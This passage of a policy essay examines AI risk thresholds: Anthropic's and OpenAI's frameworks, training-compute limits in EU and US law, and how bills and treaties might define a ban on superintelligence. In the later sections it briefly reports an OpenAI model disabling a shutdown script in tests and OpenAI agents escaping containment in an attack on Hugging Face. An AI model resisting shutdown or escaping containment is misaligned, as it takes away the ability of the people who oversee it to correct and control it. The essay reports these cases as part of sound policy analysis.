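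A CB-2 verdict would have had milder consequences than a Critical verdict has at OpenAI. Anthropic plans to respond to CB-2 by applying protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses, and by advising policymakers on how to detect such threats. The two companies' upper thresholds for biology look similar, but only OpenAI's policy requires the company to halt development when the threshold is reached.

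Anthropic also found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the speed of AI progress. This threshold contains a number, which seems to make it more exact than "significantly". The number applies to the rate of progress in what AI can do, not to researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives an example in which developers normally use three times as much computation each year and make their methods three times as efficient. Together these improvements amount to a ninefold gain a year, so doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one:

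9 × 9 = 81

An 18-fold gain would therefore fall well short, even though 18 is twice nine. Anthropic compares the rate of progress with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and that progress will speed up further if it continues.

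Anthropic had to reword this threshold twice in the five months after introducing it. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant progress, not productivity. In July it addressed the case where the rate of progress holds steady but would have fallen dramatically without AI. If a chip shortage would have halved the usual rate and AI tools restored it, AI would have doubled progress relative to what would have happened without it. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. Someone worried about how much of the research people still understand might want the threshold to cover this very case. Anthropic acknowledged in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

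METR's November study of Anthropic has a central estimate of a doubling, which falls on the threshold, and a range that extends well to either side, so it doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. The result could also depend on the choice of index, since index points may not represent equal amounts of progress, as Lewis objected.

### Who writes the thresholds

Critics object that each company writes its own thresholds, chooses the tests, judges the results and can change the rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made an early version of this complaint in 2023 about OpenAI's first framework. He was glad the framework existed, but in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* he called it very vague, judged the Critical thresholds too high, and warned that it would work only if the company honoured its spirit.

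The complaint became more pressing in February 2026. Anthropic announced on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

The old policy committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It promises to delay a model that could automate AI research only in certain situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant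 lead. Another is when all its competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. If a careless competitor is close behind, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait, though Anthropic says it might.

Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the more careful ones would lose influence. The argument is plausible when competitors are more careless, but every company can make it about its competitors. Anthropic could also have made it in 2023, since it already had competitors when it adopted its original commitment.

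The usual defence of such changes, that thresholds have to change as understanding does, is right about some of them. Anthropic's first policy set a threshold at a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, partly because the company wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level first described, did not call for stronger safeguards, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. Physicists in the 1940s also revised their estimate of the critical mass many times, and they were right to abandon the figure of 600 grams.

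But this defence works better for changes to the description of a danger than for changes to what a company must do about it. Nothing Anthropic learned about biology or AI research explains why its duty to delay should depend on its lead over a rival. That change came from a judgement about competition, which may be a good one but should be defended on those grounds.

In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed what those safeguards had to protect against by excluding all sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users bypassing the model's restrictions, not from a few employees stealing the model. The explanation is reasonable, but it would be easier to trust if Anthropic had given it long before the company had to meet the standard.

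Outsiders could take over part of the work. Sarma and colleagues want capability testing to be based permanently outside the leading laboratories. They also favour observable triggers, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, though someone would still have to decide how to measure that share. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which companies must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This lets outsiders see more, but it does not let them decide whether a model is Critical.

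Another approach is to make safeguards depend less on whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, describes containing models during research, testing their alignment and watching them closely during internal use, and adding protections against misuse when customers get access. If all the most capable models receive these protections from the start, a mistaken judgment about one of them does less damage. But the company then bears the burden of these precautions for all of those models, not only for the ones whose status is uncertain.

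On 30 November OpenAI proposed that the leading developers adopt shared thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI is ready to give up superintelligence if humanity cannot control it* (2026), the company suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which it considers the closest thing a model has to an IQ score. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI acknowledged that measuring a system's intelligence does not guarantee that people can control it, and proposed that developers first show that they can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. Shared thresholds would stop each company from setting its own, but perplexity depends on the test text, so the companies would need to agree on a text that none of their models had seen.

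## Training compute as a legal stand-in for capability

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a law that relies on test results can take effect only late in a model's development. Lawmakers who want an earlier warning have turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company has to estimate this number before training begins, because it must reserve thousands of chips for weeks or months.

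*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using training compute as a stand-in for capability. Compute is a single number that a company can calculate easily, and it correlates with capability. A developer could deliberately lower a model's benchmark score without reducing its ability, but cutting compute while using the same training methods would make the model worse. The firm that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the training data or the model's design. A compute threshold also spares most small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final training run of 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) cost about $7 million in 2024, and that a run of 10²⁶ cost about $70 million.

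### Counting the operations

Laws usually state the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The limit is a total number of operations, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. A thousand of them running at full speed would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

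Outsiders who know the size of a model and of its training data can estimate its compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. To predict one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations each, which makes six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

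6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

The other method starts from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but achieves 40 per cent of it:

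10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An inspector can check one estimate against the other. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean. The difference is small compared with the factor of ten between most legal limits, but it could determine whether a model near a limit exceeds it.

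The formula gives badly wrong answers if someone uses the wrong N. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and the smaller number is the correct N. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

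People also disagree about which computation to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of text, because later stages usually added about 1 per cent. DeepSeek then spent roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on those later stages. Erben and colleagues, a group that includes Heim, now want to count all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters, and any that produces training material tailored to the model as it learns. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

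### Limits in force and in draft

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Commission's guidelines, reprinted by PPC Land (2025), describe this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. Under Article 51, reprinted in DATUREX's *Art. 51 AI Act*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

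The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but poses no systemic risk, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the burden of proof lies with the provider and that the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the limit. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as having systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions.

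The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that limit. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and it considers factors such as benchmark results, training data and number of users. The limit therefore assigns the burden of proof but does not decide the final classification.

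A lower compute threshold helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the guidelines cover models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate language, or images or video from text. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used this much compute and another 126 that might have.

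Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

American laws use a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, calls a model above this threshold a "frontier model" and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) towards the total. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also publish a safety framework if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue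 in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 has no counterpart to the European rebuttal or designation. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is exempt and one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ is covered, regardless of how capable or harmful either is.

A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, sets much lower limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. They therefore propose banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the level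 of leading models in August 2025. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit by then. People could keep using these models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

The draft's lowest limit, 10²² FLOP, is based on what inspectors can realistically monitor. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach it in about a week at full speed. The draft would let people keep clusters of up to sixteen such chips without monitoring. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a secret violation on one would be very slow.

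| FLOP | Rule | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the training |
| 10²³ | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of existing models |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | The model may count as general-purpose |
| 10²⁴ | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Ban on new training |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The model is presumed to pose systemic risk |
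| 10²⁶ | California and New York | Frontier-model duties, with more for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |

The draft treaty would ban training at a hundredth of California's reporting threshold. Part of the gap reflects the different purposes of the two rules. A report is still useful if it comes slightly late, but a ban on a catastrophic technology has to take effect before anyone develops it. The Sanders–Casar bill's threshold for a pause, 10²⁵, falls between the two.

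### How well compute predicts capability

The best evidence for the proxy is that models trained with more compute predict text better, with great regularity. Erben and colleagues point to data on 231 language models that show this trend. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a formula to the pattern:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token. E is the error that would remain for a perfect model, since text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model gets more parameters and more training text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments.

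With their constants, the formula gives the model with 400 billion parameters a perplexity of about 6.2, meaning that it is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 6.2 equally likely ones. A model trained with a tenth of the compute, with the reduction split evenly between parameters and text, has a perplexity of about 6.5. The improvement is predictable, but a regulator cannot tell from the formula whether it lets the larger model find unknown flaws in a browser.

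Heim and Koessler acknowledge this gap. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts combined performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any one task, which is what a regulator worried about a single dangerous ability needs to predict.

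Developers can also improve a model after pre-training with little extra compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with only 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 per cent on school mathematics problems after extra training that used about 2 per cent of its original compute. Small models seem to gain less flexibility across subjects, so a high score in mathematics doesn't mean that one can match the largest models overall. But even among leading models, the more capable one may have used less training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

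Computation used to run a model does not count as training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a legal limit could match models above it if users let it do far more computation on each question, for example by attempting the same task many times. But the paper also expresses doubt that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation. A law that also counted computation at use would have to regulate how people use a model as well as how they make it, and the same model file could then be below the limit on a laptop but above it in a data centre.

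Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", causes a different problem. The student can gain much of the teacher's skill with far less computation. If the law adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total, even a tiny student of a frontier model counts as a frontier model, but if the law leaves it out, a very capable student may be exempt. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to solve this by covering a distilled frontier model only if the computation for it cost more than $5 million.

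### How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date

Better algorithms loosen the link for every developer at once. Suppose training becomes g times as efficient each year, so that a given ability needs g times less compute. The time until an ability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 10²⁵ is:

t = log 10 / log g years

If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. If efficiency increases sixfold each year, the same drop takes about 1.3 years. At the sixfold rate, a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's limit, could have an equally capable but exempt successor within 16 months.

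Estimates of g are uncertain. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, based on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). That paper estimates that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction halves about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This means a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold, so the tenfold drop would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. The paper's data end in 2023 and measure only text prediction, so they leave out later gains from reinforcement learning. A sixfold rate is therefore worth planning for, although it lies just outside the paper's interval.

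Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the invention of the transformer, the design most language models now use, made training 7.2 times as efficient. This is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate, and regulators might hear about the next such invention only after a company has used it.

A fixed compute limit permits more capable models as training becomes more efficient. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues chose the same limit for another draft treaty two years later. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023. Miotti expected this and provided for a review of the limit at least once a year.

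Scher and colleagues think frequent reviews would not be enough, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. If sixteen H100s are the most that can safely go unmonitored today, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the limit after three years would be 16/27, or about 0.6 of a chip. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, a measure they call controversial and "normally a bad idea". This restriction also replaces a number that inspectors can check with a judgement about which research is dangerous.

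### Revising the European limit

Whether the EU should raise or lower its limit depends on what the limit is for. Legislators agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023. If efficiency has tripled every year since then, a limit meant to catch the same *abilities* would have to fall by December 2026 to:

10²⁵ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

But the compute used in notable training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth has continued, a limit would have to rise to between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ to stay at the same distance from the largest models. This answer differs from the previous one by a factor of more than a thousand.

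The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a higher limit. A higher limit would also reduce the regulator's workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues advise raising the limit to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, so that the Commission can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest a limit that adjusts automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. The Commission would then not have to keep revising the limit, but companies would have to plan around what their rivals disclose.

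The argument for a lower compute limit is that some dangers don't depend on how a model ranks against others. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is no safer because a competitor has built a better one. Society may adapt, for instance by screening DNA orders better, and this could justify leaving older abilities unregulated. But someone would have to show that it had adapted, and raising the limit isn't evidence of that.

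European governments have mostly pressed to raise the compute threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted an increase to ease the burden on local firms, while experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the classification. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The first substantive amendment to the Act, in July, postponed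 many other duties, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable.

### A first filter

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

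Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds, which is to serve only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would undergo closer testing, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler compare this with American pollution rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a full risk assessment, and with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

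The force of Hooker's objection therefore depends on what a law uses the compute threshold for. The objection is most serious for the draft treaty, where 10²⁴ FLOP by itself makes training illegal unless the authorities grant an exemption. It matters least for a duty to register. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that registering a harmless model only creates some unnecessary paperwork, and that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

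But this defence only covers harmless models that the filter catches, which later tests can clear. A dangerous model that the filter misses never reaches those tests. Better algorithms, distillation and more computation when a model is run all make such misses more common. The EU can correct a miss by designating a model below the limit, provided that the Commission learns about the model in time.

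If nobody corrects the compute threshold, the result is what the Institute for Law & AI calls governance misspecification. Officials can keep accurately enforcing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations after it has stopped identifying the models the legislature was worried about. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

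### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. A law might apply, for example, to any company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would cover the company's security, its internal experiments and all its models. Regulators would no longer have to decide whether an updated model is a new one, or how much of a teacher model's training compute to add to its student's. A company's total spending also changes less than the compute used to train any one model when developers move from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

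The idea suits dangers that arise before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so the company's containment of them was what mattered. If the law counts affiliates together, splitting a company's research budget into small pieces is also harder than training a model just below a compute limit.

A spending threshold is still a proxy, and it misses a small group that copies or distils a powerful model. It also covers a large company that spends its billion dollars on harmless AI, such as software for sorting parcels, unless the law also includes some test of the models themselves. SB 53 includes such a test, but combines it with a threshold for revenue instead of spending, and a new company's revenue can differ greatly from its spending. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a model with 10²⁷ operations before it sold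 anything. California would require it to report safety incidents, but not to publish a safety framework, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

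## Drafting a ban on superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence has to meet a higher standard than a reporting threshold. A badly chosen threshold creates unnecessary paperwork for some developers, but a ban must describe something that nobody is allowed to build, and people could go to prison if they misjudge what the description covers.

### The case against defining a ban by extinction

In 2025 the lawyer Katalina Hernández argued in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* that many proposed bans describe their target in a way no legal system could use. She kept seeing proposals that defined AGI as, roughly, whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. A ban has to take effect before the extinction, but she reasoned that a law that identifies its target only by the outcome can't take effect until the outcome has happened.

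She models her alternative on nuclear treaties, which she says restrict measurable precursors such as quantities of plutonium and missile ranges. She argues that a ban on AGI should likewise name the abilities that would make extinction possible. As examples, she suggests an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale and systematically deceive people. The nuclear figures she cites are not treaty limits, but her argument depends only on the weaker claim that governments can restrict the precursors to a catastrophe.

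Hernández's claim about timing is true of an outcome but not of the ability to cause it. A law against owning a bomb, unlike a law against murder, applies before anyone has died. The ability to cause extinction is a disposition, like solubility, so a machine could have it without ever using it, and a law could prohibit building the machine from the start. Even the phrase she criticises describes a possibility, because it includes the words "could lead to".

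Her objection is stronger as a point about evidence. Experts who examine a suspected bomb have seen other bombs explode, but nobody has seen an AI overpower humanity, and nobody can safely let one try. Prosecutors would have to argue from the kind of precursors Hernández wants the law to name, such as the machine's ability to break into well-protected computers or hide its abilities from testers. A ban can therefore mention extinction, provided it also specifies what would show that a machine could cause it.

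Hernández expected lawmakers to copy the EU's AI Act, which prohibits practices such as social scoring. The Act forbids selling or using such systems but not developing them, and it relies mostly on fines, which a rich company can treat as a business expense. She wants strict liability instead, under which a developer that violates the ban is liable whatever it intended. She also predicted that policymakers who got no help with definitions would fall back on compute limits.

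### Whether a fuzzy line is good enough

The writer TsviBT, whom Hernández quotes, asked whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are really a problem when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Drivers, for example, must take reasonable care, and no statute lists everything this involves. In 1913 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that the criminal part of antitrust law was too vague. Justice Holmes observed that a person's fate often depends on whether they judge some matter of degree the way a jury later will.

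Hernández answers that society can absorb the errors of ordinary law. A court that mistakes manslaughter for murder does a terrible thing to one defendant, but civilisation continues. She compares a weak ban to tax law, which multinationals avoid so well that they achieve perhaps 80 per cent of what legislators meant to prevent. For AGI, one success may be enough. If five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a lawful way around a ban, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

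1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

This is a good reason to want few errors, but exact wording doesn't always reduce them. Tax codes are among the most exact laws, and advisers use that exactness to work out how far a client can go without breaking the law. Britain responded in 2013 with a deliberately vague rule. It lets tax officials cancel an arrangement that complies with every specific provision if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action.

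The 1994 US assault weapons ban had the same problem. It named particular guns and listed features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed the features and kept selling rifles that fired the same ammunition just as fast.

Some supporters of an AI ban reply to Hernández that a broad ban now is better than a precise one too late. Because nobody knows where the danger begins, they think the first version should forbid everything that isn't clearly safe, and governments can narrow it as they learn more. While governments wait for a better definition, developers get closer to the danger and the industry has time to gain political influence. But a broad ban also stops useful work, which makes it harder to pass. The reply is more persuasive for a temporary pause, which would delay harmless research, than for a permanent criminal ban, under which someone could go to prison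 for it.

### A draft treaty and a public statement

A draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, combines a vague definition with exact limits. It defines artificial superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The draft calls this an operational definition but gives no procedure for deciding whether an AI meets it.

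The draft limits training runs and clusters of chips, and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission from a new international agency is trying to create superintelligence. An inspector therefore has to prove only that someone exceeded a limit without permission, not that a machine could destroy humanity.

The limits are much more exact than the definition. The draft restricts clusters with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which it also states as a speed:

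16 × 990 trillion = 15,840 trillion operations per second

Because the limit is stated as a speed, it can cover chips that nobody has designed yet. It also applies to chips "networked to perform workloads together", so a developer can't avoid it by spreading chips across several buildings. So a treaty can define its target by an outcome and still enforce the ban through precursors. Defining the outcome also helps officials when they have to revise the limits, because they can see what the limits are for.

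The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a law but does not draft one. The law would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. This wording may be enough for a campaign, but a statute would also have to specify how many scientists make a consensus, and how to treat a system that outperforms everyone at most tasks but not essentially all.

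### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day, according to Congress.wiki. The department would also have to assess how near developers are to superintelligence, which the bill doesn't ban, and prepare options for extreme cases, possibly including nationalisation.

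Summaries of the definition of superintelligence in S. 2938 differ on whether a system must outperform people. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes an AI that can act on its own for long stretches in open-ended settings, can "match or exceed" people at most kinds of mental work, and might be able to alter itself to escape human control. Congress Docket describes the required performance as "superhuman", which would exclude a system that only matched people.

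Another Senate bill, S. 2604, also uses the phrase "match or exceed", but to define artificial *general* intelligence. In the text reprinted by Bill Sponsor, the term means systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". A system that qualifies as general intelligence under S. 2604 could therefore also meet much of the other bill's definition of superintelligence.

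### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill have described what they want to ban in several ways. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, with a separate summary. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints a second release from 23 September.

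| Document | Comparison with humans | Ability to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Can overthrow human governments, or has dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands" |
| Summary, 3 September | Can "match or exceed" humans across a "broad range" of domains or tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government |
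| Release, 23 September | "Exceeds" humans across "most domains" | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

A court would apply the bill's text, not a summary or a press release, but the differences between them show how much a few words can change what a ban covers. A system that is as good as people at 40 out of 100 kinds of mental work matches them across a broad range of tasks, but not most tasks. A program that floods social media with false election results might undermine a government without being able to overthrow it, although the word "including" suggests that undermining a government counts only as a way of disempowering humanity.

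The two documents of 3 September also differ on resistance to shutdown. Under the release, it is one of the abilities that would make a system illegal. Under the Sanders and Casar summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which implies that the system itself would be allowed to remain. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's model o3 had sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down during tests. Read literally, the ban described in the release would have applied to o3, which was already on sale.

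Both versions combine the permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI, which would last until the new agency had rules and a review process in place. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill includes the compute limit that Hernández expected, but also the prison terms she thought unlikely. Landes adds that the Senate version, S. 5493, and the House version, H.R. 10538, were both still in committee after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

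### Four test cases

Drafters can test a definition by applying it to systems that people might really build. The draft treaty and the two fuller descriptions of the Sanders–Casar bill give different answers:

| Case | Draft treaty | Summary, 3 September | Release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| A current frontier model | Not superintelligence, but training a new one would need permission | Probably banned | Disputable |
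| A system superhuman only at virology | Superintelligence only if it could carry out the destruction itself | Probably not banned | Possibly banned |
| Many agents, dangerous only together | Superintelligence if they count as one system | Possibly banned | Unclear |
| A model dangerous after a slight change | Unclear, but the training limits still apply | Banned if the change is easy | Unclear |

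OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Astra can draft contracts, build games and find unknown flaws in software, so its developers would struggle to deny that it matches people across a broad range of tasks. They could more easily deny that it "exceeds" people in "most domains".

They could also argue from the bill's structure that if the permanent ban already covered today's best models, the temporary pause would be nearly redundant. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law pointless, and the Reagan administration's lawyer applied the same principle when he interpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A judge might therefore read the ban narrowly so that the pause still has an effect.

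The virology system could design a pathogen but do nothing else well, so it would fail any comparison across many domains. It would also fail the Hawley–Blumenthal definition if, as LegisLetter's description suggests, a system must have all the listed features. Whether it could disempower humanity depends on who grows and releases the virus. If the system has to "plan and execute" the attack, one that leaves those steps to people probably doesn't qualify. The release of 23 September omits those words, but an Associated Press report on the bill, carried by the Los Angeles Times, includes them. According to Common Dreams, Casar told reporters that the bill also prohibits using AI to design biological weapons, which would address this case separately. That explicit prohibition is much closer to what Hernández asked for.

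Groups of agents already exist. In the Hugging Face attack, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The summary's clause on disempowerment refers to "AI systems", while the later release refers to "an AI". Under US law, courts read a singular noun as including the plural unless the context indicates otherwise. Even so, "an AI" could mean several AIs that each meet the definition, which would exclude a group that meets it only together.

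The draft treaty's definition of AI as "a computational system" seems broad enough to include a network of agents. But if the agents belonged to ten companies, no single company would have built the dangerous system, and each could say its own part was harmless.

The last case depends on what "easily" means. Someone with a copy of a model can often remove its trained refusals cheaply, while adding an ability it never had may take a large research team. Federal gun law similarly covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and in 2025 the Supreme Court held that this can include a kit of unassembled parts. The evidence showed that a government employee who had never seen one such kit before built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes. Without a defined test, an AI developer would have to guess how skilled the person modifying the model will be. A statute could set one, such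 as what ten engineers could do in a month with a stated amount of compute.

### Prison terms and vagueness

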